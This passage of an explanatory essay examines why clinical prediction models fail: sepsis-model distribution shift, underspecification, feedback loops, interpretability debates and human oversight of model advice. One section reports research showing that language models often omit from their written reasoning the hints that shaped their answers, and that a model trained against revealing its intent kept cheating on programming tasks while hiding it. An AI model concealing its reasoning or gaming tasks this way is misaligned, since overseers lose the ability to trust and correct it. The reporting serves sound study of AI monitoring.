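Not all of this shortfall came from distribution shift. The Michigan team used a different definition of sepsis and counted only predictions made before its onset, and Singh said that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong. A later study isolates the effect of shift better because it compared nine hospitals in one network, with more than 800,000 patient encounters. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. This makes sense because a fever or an abnormal blood count is a weaker sign of sepsis in someone whose cancer could also explain it.

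The mix of patients can change a model's score even within one group of hospitals. At Mass General Brigham, the second version's AUC was 89% for all visits but only 75% for patients admitted through the emergency department. In about two-thirds of all visits, the emergency department treated the patient and sent them home. Hardly any of these patients had sepsis, and most were probably easy to rank below someone who did. A hospital that wants warnings about patients on its wards should therefore expect the model to perform worse than it did across all visits.

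Epic designed the second version so that each hospital could refit it to its own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters and compared it with the original on the same patients. The new version was better at all four health systems, with AUCs between 82% and 92%, compared with 65% to 84% for the original. The study can't show how much of the gain came from refitting, because Epic had also changed the algorithm and the label.

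The sites still differed widely. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the threshold at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients. Even with a threshold suited to each site, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the original four years after the Michigan study.

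The original model may still have helped some patients. In a randomised trial in the emergency department at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, staff received the model's warnings for only some patients. Those patients got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than the others. A weak predictor can be useful if it prompts someone to examine a patient an hour earlier. This is one trial in one emergency department, but it shows that a poor AUC doesn't prove a model is useless.

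### Equally accurate models that behave differently

Even when the data are sound, a test may be unable to distinguish between models that will behave very differently in use. D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, called this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). One of their examples is an epidemic. Let $\beta$ be the number of people each infected person infects per day at the start, and $\gamma$ the rate at which infected people recover. In the first weeks, the number of infected people grows roughly as

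$$I(t)\approx I_0\,e^{(\beta-\gamma)t}$$

Early case counts therefore reveal the difference between $\beta$ and $\gamma$ but not their separate values. Suppose the counts imply a difference of 0.2. The pair 0.3 and 0.1 would fit, and so would the pair 0.6 and 0.4. In the standard model of an epidemic, with $R=\beta/\gamma$, the share of the population infected at the peak is

$$1-\frac{1+\ln R}{R}$$

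The first pair gives an $R$ of 3 and a peak of 30%, and the second gives an $R$ of 1.5 and a peak of 6%. A city's hospitals might cope with the second peak but not the first, yet testing on held-out early data would not help anyone choose between the two pairs.

A huge number of different parameter values can make a deep network fit its training data about equally well. Training starts from random values, which influence the final ones. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting values. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out photographs, but their accuracy on pixelated versions varied more than ten times as widely. Similarly, networks for detecting diabetic eye disease agreed closely on images from familiar types of camera but less closely on images from a type that wasn't in the training data. A hospital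 that buys one of these networks can't tell from the usual test score how well it will work with a new type of camera.

D'Amour and colleagues suggest testing models on cases designed to expose such differences. A 2025 study led by Danfeng Yao and Tanmoy Sarkar Pias did something like this for models that predict deaths in hospital. The researchers worked with doctors to construct test cases of patients in critical or worsening condition, and the models failed to recognise 66% of them, according to Virginia Tech's *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations*. Models that predict five-year survival from breast and lung cancer had similar weaknesses.

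A plausible reason is that extremely abnormal readings are rare in the training data, so mistakes on them add little to the average loss. They are just as rare in held-out cases, so these mistakes hardly change the usual score either. The study doesn't support the university's claim, in its announcement, that 66% of critical injuries in hospitals would go unnoticed if these models were in use. The 66% is a share of test cases that the researchers made difficult, and hospital staff also watch the patient. Still, a model meant to warn of danger should respond to dangerous readings. Yao recommends building medical knowledge into the models, because patient data alone leave too many blind spots. Tests like hers can find these gaps only for conditions that somebody thinks to test.

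### When predictions change the outcomes

Feedback develops after a hospital starts using a model, whereas the other faults are present from the first day. People act on the model's predictions, which changes the outcomes that builders will use to fit the next model. Suppose patients with a certain pattern of test results have a 40% risk of dying without prompt treatment and a 20% risk with it. A model correctly predicts 40%, the hospital promptly treats everyone above 25%, and 20% of these patients die. If the builders refit the model to the new records, it will predict a 20% risk for these patients. They will then fall below the threshold, the hospital will stop treating them promptly, and their death rate will return to 40%.

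Past care can distort a first model's predictions in the same way. For example, pneumonia patients with asthma appeared to be at low risk because hospitals had treated them intensively. Once a model is in use, the problem can recur with every refit.

Akhil Vaid and colleagues at Mount Sinai simulated the effect using 130,000 critical care admissions in New York and Boston. They held sensitivity at 90% and measured the loss of specificity. Models that predict death lost between 9% and 39% after a single refit, which is the usual remedy for distribution shift. A new model for predicting death lost between 8% and 15% if the hospital was already using another model to prevent kidney injury, because preventing the injury also prevents some deaths. In Eskenazi's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid calls this a "model-eat-model world". The size of these losses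 depends on the researchers' assumptions about how often doctors follow the predictions and how well the treatment works, but it is hard to dispute that specificity would fall.

Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. A sepsis warning may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders help the patient meet the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis, so the alarm counts as correct partly because it went off. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates had not changed after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small. They add that the field has no standard solution to the problem.

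One partial solution is to keep some cases away from the model. For *It Comes in Notebooks*, Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners about putting models into use. One practitioner marks the share of the company's internet traffic that no model handles and retrains only on that. A hospital that did the same would have to withhold the model from some patients, which is easy to justify before the model has been shown to help but much harder afterwards. Vaid recommends that hospitals at least record which patients' care the predictions have influenced.

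### The work of looking after data

Many of these faults begin with data that nobody had the time or the responsibility to check. In *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021), Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 53 practitioners in India, Africa and the United States who were building models for high-stakes uses such as health care. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early data problem caused later ones. For example, models trained on clean data failed on images from dusty or slightly displaced cameras. Practitioners said employers and journals rewarded new models far more than careful data work.

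Interviews from 2025 suggest that this has changed little, even where the law now requires good data. For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, Wang and Groth (2026) interviewed 14 people in the European Union, ten who worked directly with data or models and four in legal and compliance roles. One manager said that by the time data reached the team, "no one really knows who validated what". One engineer's team diagrammed where its data came from only after something had gone wrong. Others knew that a model did badly for some groups, but the business wanted to keep it running while they looked for a solution.

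An average can hide poor performance for a small group. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 90%, except in a group that makes up 5% of the patients with the disease, where its sensitivity is 50%. Its overall sensitivity is still 88%. Marzyeh Ghassemi, now a professor at MIT, had published several papers on predicting patients' outcomes before a member of her PhD committee asked whether she had checked the results for different groups. *The downside of machine learning in health care* (Nadis, 2022) reports that she then found, to her surprise, that models often did worse for groups including Black women. Checking is now easy if the records identify the relevant groups. Fixing the problem can require new data, and refitting a model can't correct some of the errors in existing data. Pulse oximeters, for example, measure blood oxygen less accurately in people with darker skin, especially when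 oxygen is low.

Checks that builders make as they develop a model can disappear when it goes into use. Builders usually work in notebooks, documents that show the result of each step next to the code, so they tend to notice a strange column of numbers. Once the code runs automatically, nobody looks at those results. One of Shome's interviewees recalled a change to a database query that quietly corrupted the data without stopping the system, and could have caused "close to millions of euros in damages". The developers had chosen not to tell the operations team about their decisions, to save time. The company then added automatic alerts.

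Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 practitioners and found that 70% had run into problems with models in use, most often declining or incorrect output. About 40% said that finding and fixing a problem took three days or more, which would be a long time for a hospital ward to rely on a faulty alarm. Although 77% monitored their models, some said they had trouble keeping up with the many false alerts.

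About three-quarters of those who monitored their models had run into problems, compared with about half of those who didn't. Perhaps people start monitoring after something goes wrong. Some of those who don't monitor probably also have problems they haven't noticed.

### Don't people have the same problems?

Defenders of learned models rightly reply that people often meet unfamiliar cases and use poor proxies too. A doctor who moves from a cancer hospital to a village clinic may overestimate how common cancer is among the new patients. Doctors also learn from outcomes that their own treatment has changed, and most never check whether they do worse for some groups. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors helped decide which patients entered the programme, but they corrected only a small part of the model's bias.

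Models are also easier to correct than doctors, because thousands of doctors can't be retrained quickly. Changing one label removed most of the measured bias in the cost model, and the manufacturer could send the correction to every customer.

The reply doesn't work for leakage, because a leak makes the test score wrong and the builders don't yet know how the model compares with anyone. The reply is also weaker for shortcuts and sudden shifts. A radiologist who received a pile of children's scans in a study of adults would probably ask why, whereas most networks would return a probability for each scan. People can be overconfident too, but a doctor on the first day in a new hospital knows it is new and can ask a colleague.

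The best comparison is therefore between a model and the people it would help, on the same patients in the same place. The 2021 Michigan study allows a rough comparison of this kind. The sepsis model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, or about one for every 38 hospitalisations it flagged. If a nurse needed five minutes to check each flag, finding one such patient would take a little over three hours. Many hospitals would consider that time well spent, provided the nurse checked every flag with equal care.

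## Should people rely on a model they cannot read?

Brian Lee discovered his model's odd use of pap smears because he could read its weights. People can't read a black-box model this way, either because it is too complex to follow from input to output or because its owner keeps it secret. Researchers have argued about whether to trust such models with high-stakes decisions since the mid-1990s, when members of a pneumonia project decided against using their most accurate model.

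### The pneumonia project

Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. This would save money, and patients with mild pneumonia would usually be more comfortable there. The data covered 14,199 adult patients from 78 American hospitals (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997, *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*). About 11% of the patients had died. Each record contained 46 findings, such as the patient's age, blood pressure and history of asthma. The researchers fitted eight kinds of model to 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

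The project's doctors wanted no more than about 1% of the patients in the low-risk group to die. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes one attempt to achieve this with a program that learned if-then rules from the data. One version put 1,521 of the test patients in the low-risk group, and 15 of them died. Its accuracy was only 45% because it put most of the survivors in the high-risk group. The most accurate version, at 90%, put almost everyone in the low-risk group, including 422 patients who died.

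Rich Caruana, then a graduate student, trained a neural network for the project. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recall in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that it was the most accurate model. On one dataset its AUC was 86%, compared with 77% for logistic regression, but on the 14,199 patients it led by only about two points. Cooper and colleagues instead measured the share of patients predicted to survive who died, and found all eight models within one percentage point of each other. They estimated that it would take at least 27,000 test cases, and usually far more, to show that any other model differed from logistic regression.

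The rule-learning program produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017) says in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the team asked doctors about it. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger for someone with pneumonia, but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing, so they seek help early, and hospitals treat them as high-risk patients and often send them straight to intensive care. Caruana said in an interview with Microsoft Research (2018) that this care left them with almost half the risk of death of other patients.

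The network had presumably learned the same pattern. The team knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining the network without the asthma patients, but worried about similar patterns that the rule-learning program had missed. For example, if hospitals also treated pregnant women aggressively, the network might recommend sending them home. The team therefore decided to use only models that people could read, such as logistic regression. Logistic regression had also associated asthma with lower risk, but its builders could correct this by changing one weight.

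Cooper and colleagues mention neither the asthma rule nor this decision in their paper, so the story depends on Caruana's later accounts. They do list the difficulty of inspecting or modifying a trained network as a weakness.

### A true pattern and a dangerous decision

The asthma rule describes what happened to these patients correctly. Whether it is safe to use depends on what the prediction is for. The model estimates

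$$P(\text{death}\mid\text{findings, usual hospital care})$$

but a doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs to know

$$P(\text{death}\mid\text{findings, treatment at home})$$

Suppose a patient with asthma has a 6% risk of dying in hospital and a 20% risk at home, while another patient's risks are 11% and 13%. The model would rate the patient with asthma as safer to send home, even though admission lowers that patient's risk by 14 percentage points and the other's by only two.

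An insurer could safely use the same model to forecast how many patients will survive, so that it can set aside money for their care next year. As long as the insurer doesn't change how hospitals treat anyone, the asthma pattern makes the forecast more accurate.

Held-out cases could not have exposed the problem, because those patients had also received the usual care. More records of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong probability. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged that they were assuming patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Patients with asthma seem to violate that assumption. Randomly sending patients home would have tested it, but the researchers considered this unethical because some of those patients would need hospital care. They planned to study records of patients treated at home, and suggested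 a trial in which only some doctors would have access to the model.

### A model made of curves

Caruana later worked on models that would be as accurate as his network but still readable. He and his colleagues started with the generalised additive model, which statisticians had invented in the 1980s. It gives each input its own curve and adds up the heights of the curves at the patient's values. Caruana and colleagues also allowed some pairs of inputs to have a joint effect. If $p$ is the probability of death, the model is

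$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $\beta_0$ sets the average risk, $f_j$ is the curve for input $x_j$, and $f_{ij}$ is the joint effect of a pair, which a heat map can display. In logistic regression, each curve is a straight line. The newer method builds flexible curves out of many small decision trees, then searches the remaining errors for pairs worth adding. The pneumonia model used ten of the 1,035 possible pairs.

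A doctor can reproduce a prediction by reading heights off the curves. Suppose a patient's risk would be 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, before counting age and temperature. Being 86 adds 0.35 to the log-odds, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. Together they multiply the odds by at least $e^{1.35}\approx 3.9$, which raises the risk to at least 30%.

The asthma curve showed a lower risk, as expected. An expert could flatten it, so that asthma no longer affected the prediction, or redraw it to show a higher risk. The model also associated a history of chest pain and chronic lung disease with lower risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause. In later accounts, Caruana adds heart disease, which seemed even more protective than asthma. Someone who has had a heart attack and wakes up with a strange feeling in the chest may be in an ambulance within an hour. The rule-learning program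 had not reported these patterns. This supports the team's decision not to use the network, although nobody has shown that the network had also learned these patterns.

Flattening a curve is safer than deleting the input before fitting. If builders delete asthma from the data, the model may learn part of the same pattern from wheezing, another input. But the hospital records can't show how high the asthma curve should be for patients at home, so an expert who redraws it has to rely on other evidence or guess.

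Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, tested this kind of editing on a different problem. They fitted models to a telephone survey of 442,067 American adults to identify those who had had a heart attack. With a single threshold for both sexes, their additive model identified 89% of the men who had had one and 75% of the women who had. Removing every term that involved sex still left a gap of about four points, because other inputs carried information about sex. Also adjusting the baseline for each sex reduced the gap to one point.

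Setting separate thresholds for men and women worked about as well, even for a black-box model. The curves helped show where the gap came from, but the researchers could measure and close it without them. Error rates on hospital patients don't reveal the asthma problem, however, so someone has to see the pattern, or already suspect it, to know anything is wrong.

### Rudin's argument

Many builders keep the black box and add an explanation afterwards. One method is to fit a simple second model to the black box's predictions and read that model instead. Another is SHAP, the tool that Naqvi and colleagues gave to their data scientists. For images, a saliency map highlights the areas that most affected the prediction.

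Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that builders should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She points out that an explanation can't match the original model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. If a simple model used as the explanation agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and its reader may not know which cases those are.

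An explanation can predict a black box's output correctly and still give the wrong reason for it. ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, and this model used race. Rudin argues that ProPublica should not have concluded that COMPAS also depends on race, because age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern. Her objection doesn't affect the unequal error rates that ProPublica reported, which anyone can calculate without knowing how COMPAS works.

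Saliency maps have a different weakness. They show which parts of an image influenced a network's output, but not how the network used those parts. Rudin presents two maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same.

Secrecy and complexity also cause practical problems. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to do that themselves, but Rudin suspects many don't know this. The score also requires more than 130 inputs, and if staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error. Rudin's alternative is a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. In Broward County its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS,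 and a defendant could check the result in seconds.

COMPAS might be readable if its owner published it. Rudin blames the market for this secrecy, since a company can't easily charge for a rule that fits on a card. She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require companies to report how well interpretable models do on the same task. This seems easier to defend because it would produce the evidence needed to decide whether a ban was justified.

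Her case against explanations is stronger for defendants, who need the actual reason for a decision, than for builders looking for faults. A builder can treat a rough explanation as a clue and test it, for example by changing one input and seeing how the prediction changes. Naqvi and colleagues' experts might have caught more faults if they had treated SHAP's odd results this way.

### How much accuracy do readable models lose?

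Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. The evidence mostly supports her for tabular data with meaningful columns, such as age or blood pressure. The table compares AUCs from Caruana and colleagues' two hospital problems and from Bin Tareaf and colleagues' survey, after the latter group removed two inputs that leaked the answer.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital within 30 days | Past heart attack |
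|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84.3% | 75.2% | 84.1% |
| Additive model with pairs | 85.8% | 78.3% | 84.3% |
| Random forest | 84.6% | 76.7% | 84.1% |
| Boosted trees (best version) | 84.9% | 78.4% | 84.4% |

Random forests and boosted trees combine many decision trees, so they are black boxes. The additive model was at most 0.1 points behind them. In the survey, it also matched a neural network and two much larger models that other researchers had already trained on many tables. One of those took 19 minutes to score 88,413 people, while the additive model took a tenth of a second. Logistic regression did noticeably worse at predicting returns to hospital, so the simplest readable model is not always good enough.

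Caruana helped develop this kind of additive model, which is a reason to look for other evidence. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, cite a separate comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. They also tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably show which would perform best. Builders who find one readable model inaccurate should therefore try others before turning to a black box.

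Rudin explains why a simple model so often predicts about as well as a complex one. Many models usually fit a finite dataset about equally well, and a large enough collection of them will probably include a simple one. D'Amour and colleagues worried about this abundance because equally accurate models can behave differently in use, but Rudin sees it as an opportunity to choose a model that people can check.

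Even on tabular data, additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends heavily on several inputs acting together, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes. If a drug were dangerous only for elderly patients with kidney disease who also took a second drug, no sum of single-input curves and pairwise terms could represent the risk exactly.

Accurate models can also become too large to read in full. The model that predicts returns to hospital has more than 4,000 terms, though a doctor can still look up the few that matter most for one patient. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, an important reason was 19 admissions in the past year. But this doesn't help someone checking the whole model for dangerous patterns before anyone uses it. Caruana and colleagues suggest starting with the most important terms, which could miss a pattern that affects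 only a rare group.

Images are harder, since a single pixel has no meaning. Rudin describes networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a bird, one might match its head and throat with those of a known sparrow, then add up the similarities. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on. A person can see which parts the network matched, but can't easily read how it calculated their similarity, because a deep network still does that step. A radiologist might see that the network matched a shadow to an earlier tumour without learning whether it had responded to the shadow's shape or to the type of scanner.

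Free text is also hard to capture with a simple model. The meaning of "pneumonia" in a doctor's note changes if "no sign of" comes before it, and longer sentences contain dependencies that a model with a separate curve for each word can't represent. A hospital can turn notes into a table of findings and fit a readable model to that, but extracting the findings may itself require a language model.

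### Medicine already uses things nobody understands

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand how lithium treats bipolar disorder. The philosopher Alex John London uses these examples in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) to argue that good evidence of benefit can matter more than an explanation. A randomised trial can provide that evidence for a model as well as for a drug.

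This is a good reply to anyone who would reject every black box, since refusing a model that helps patients also does harm. But the pneumonia network had not been through a trial, and a trial would have had to expose patients with asthma to the danger to discover it. If few patients had asthma, the overall result might even have been favourable. People who read a model before a trial can remove such a fault before it hurts anyone, and the trial can then reveal faults they missed.

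Another reply is that people are black boxes too. In *Transparency and interpretability of clinical prediction models*, Peek (2018) quotes the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who notes that people's accounts of their decisions are unlikely to reveal how their brains reached them. The reasons a doctor gives may therefore have been worked out after the decision. This weakens the demand that every model be fully transparent, but it doesn't justify choosing an unreadable model over a readable one that predicts equally well.

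### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Readable models are safer only if someone reads them correctly. Caruana and colleagues warn that their curves show correlations, not causes, and that a curve can change if builders add or remove other inputs. Their pneumonia curve jumps at age 67 and again at 86. They suggest that the first jump might be connected with retirement and the second with doctors treating patients over 85 differently, though the second could also be an accident of the data. A reader who likes neat explanations could easily trust these suggestions too much.

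In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested whether seeing how a simple model works helps people use it. In their experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some could see how it weighted each input, while others saw only its predictions. People who could see the weights of a model with few inputs were better at anticipating its predictions. But people who could see the weights were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes on unusual apartments. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded these participants.

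Adding explanations has not helped clinicians much either. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding image explanations that highlighted irrelevant areas should have warned them, but their accuracy was still 9.1 points below the level without AI, and the small improvement could easily be due to chance.

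These experiments gave people little time to learn about a model. A team that spends weeks examining one before a hospital adopts it is more likely to find its faults, which is roughly how the asthma rule came to light. Caruana told the North Carolina Medical Journal that many clinicians never want to look at the model and would prefer something like a traffic light. He also said that every model trained on medical data has learned roughly half a dozen things that are wrong for its intended use. If he is right, the builders and doctors who check a model in advance are probably best placed to find these errors, and a hospital should not rely on a busy doctor to find them at the bedside.

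### When a language model writes out its reasoning

General-purpose language models can write out readable reasoning before they answer, but this text may not describe how they reached the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it.

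Those percentages apply to models from early 2025 and to hints that were easy to use without writing anything down. Results can differ on harder tasks. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that models had trouble hiding their reasoning when they needed to write it out to solve the problem. A model's written reasoning is therefore better evidence about a long calculation than about a quick judgement.

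Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalised a model during training when its reasoning revealed that it intended to cheat on programming tasks. Under strong pressure of this kind, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing it in its reasoning.

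A doctor can check the facts and logic in a model's written reasoning against the patient's record, and a sound argument for a diagnosis is useful however the model arrived at it. It is harder for the doctor to tell what the reasoning leaves out. If a referral letter suggests a diagnosis, the model might agree with it while citing only the test results. The doctor could delete the suggestion and ask again. If the diagnosis changes, the suggestion influenced the first answer, even if the written reasoning didn't mention it.

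## Does leaving the final decision to a person make a model safe?

Hospitals, courts and agencies that use learned models usually have them advise a doctor, judge or caseworker, who makes the final decision. The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on this safeguard in *State v. Loomis* (2016), when it let judges consult COMPAS risk scores at sentencing. The court required a notice of the scores' limitations and told judges to use their discretion with each defendant.

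A judge's discretion protects a defendant only if the judge can spot the cases that COMPAS gets wrong and has enough time and authority to overrule it. To spot them, the judge needs information that the model lacks, or a better reading of the same information.

### How good does a reviewer have to be?

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question and is wrong in a share $e$ of cases. A reviewer overrules a share $h$ of its wrong answers, which corrects them, and a share $f$ of its right answers, which spoils them. The final error rate is

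$$e(1-h)+(1-e)f$$

This is lower than $e$ only if

$$\frac{h}{f}>\frac{1-e}{e}$$

If the model is wrong in 10% of cases, a reviewer can improve on its accuracy only by being more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. A reviewer who catches half of the errors must then overrule fewer than one in 18 right answers. If the model is wrong in only 2% of cases, the same reviewer must overrule fewer than about one in 100. A better model is therefore harder for a reviewer to improve on, and the reviewer also sees fewer errors to learn from.

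### Can people tell when a risk score is wrong?

Green and Chen (2019) tested this in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. They recruited 1,156 people online to predict whether defendants released before trial had been rearrested or missed a court date, and 732 to predict whether borrowers had defaulted on loans. Each participant read 40 short profiles of real cases and gave a probability for each. Each prediction was scored as 1 minus the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so higher scores are better.

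| What participants saw | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Profile and model's prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Model's prediction, after making their own | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Model's prediction, with the true outcome after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

The model's advice generally helped, but no group did as well as the model. The scores were also low. Anyone who answered 30% every time would have scored about 0.78 on bail and 0.81 on loans, better than the unaided participants did and about as well as those who saw the model's prediction.

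Participants could not judge the model's performance or their own. The more confident participants were no more accurate, and participants did not rate the model higher when it had done better on their cases. Green and Chen found evidence in only one of ten combinations of task and presentation that people relied more on the model when its prediction was better.

Participants also used the advice differently depending on the defendant's race. When the model's prediction was higher than the unaided guess, participants who saw it without first making their own moved halfway towards it for Black defendants but only about an eighth of the way for White defendants. Making people commit to their own prediction first greatly reduced this gap.

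Judges might do better than online volunteers. The participants also had almost no information that the model lacked, because the bail profiles contained only the model's inputs plus the defendant's race and sex. Copying the model would have been a good strategy. The results are therefore better evidence of how hard it is to judge a model from its outputs than of how reviewers with information of their own would perform.

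Judges have such information, but it does not guarantee good decisions. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Green and Chen note that judges in Kentucky and Virginia often rejected advice to release defendants, so the scores led to no significant and lasting increase in releases.

### Is a person with a model better than either alone?

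Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

The result depended on whether the people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Both patterns appeared in one of the pooled studies, where the AI was right 73% of the time. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with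 the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust advice about it.

The best reason to adopt a model is that it is more accurate than the people doing the job, which makes it harder to justify leaving the final decision to one of them. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, ask why anyone would involve a person in that case, apart from ethical and legal reasons. One answer is that some errors are more severe than others. A reviewer who adds several small mistakes but prevents one disaster may be worth having, though average accuracy would not reflect that benefit.

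Another answer is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. When people got explanations of the AI's output but no such feedback, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31. When people got both, the pair did better by 0.30, though the uncertainty range for that figure includes zero. No study had randomly assigned feedback, so something else about those experiments may explain the difference.

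In Green and Chen's experiment, feedback made people less accurate. After seeing the first outcome, many began to answer 0% or 100%, as if they should have known for certain. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that noisy feedback can obstruct learning, and one defendant's behaviour is very noisy evidence of whether "40%" was a good estimate. Feedback seems more promising for reading scans, where a biopsy can often show whether the reading was right.

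The type of advice also matters. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials of software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 44.7% of patients with the software and 36.7% without it. But in a trial described by Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 50 doctors reasoning through written cases had a median score of 76% with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez offers a plausible explanation, which the trial did not test, that a doctor can check a marked spot by looking at it, but checking a fluent argument for a diagnosis takes nearly as much work as making the diagnosis.

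### What happens when the advice is wrong?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led a person to reject it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by giving 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct. The researchers had made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

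| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so some of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping rather than wrong ones doing harm. Sánchez also points out that systems in clinical use are wrong far less often. That makes the problem smaller but harder to notice. If only 1% of suggestions were wrong and the very experienced radiologists behaved the same way, their overall accuracy would fall by less than half a percentage point. A hospital that tracked only average accuracy would not see that these radiologists were misreading more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions.

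An AI system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and included an unusually large number of AI errors, but the result is worrying for any safeguard that relies on a person to catch what the model misses.

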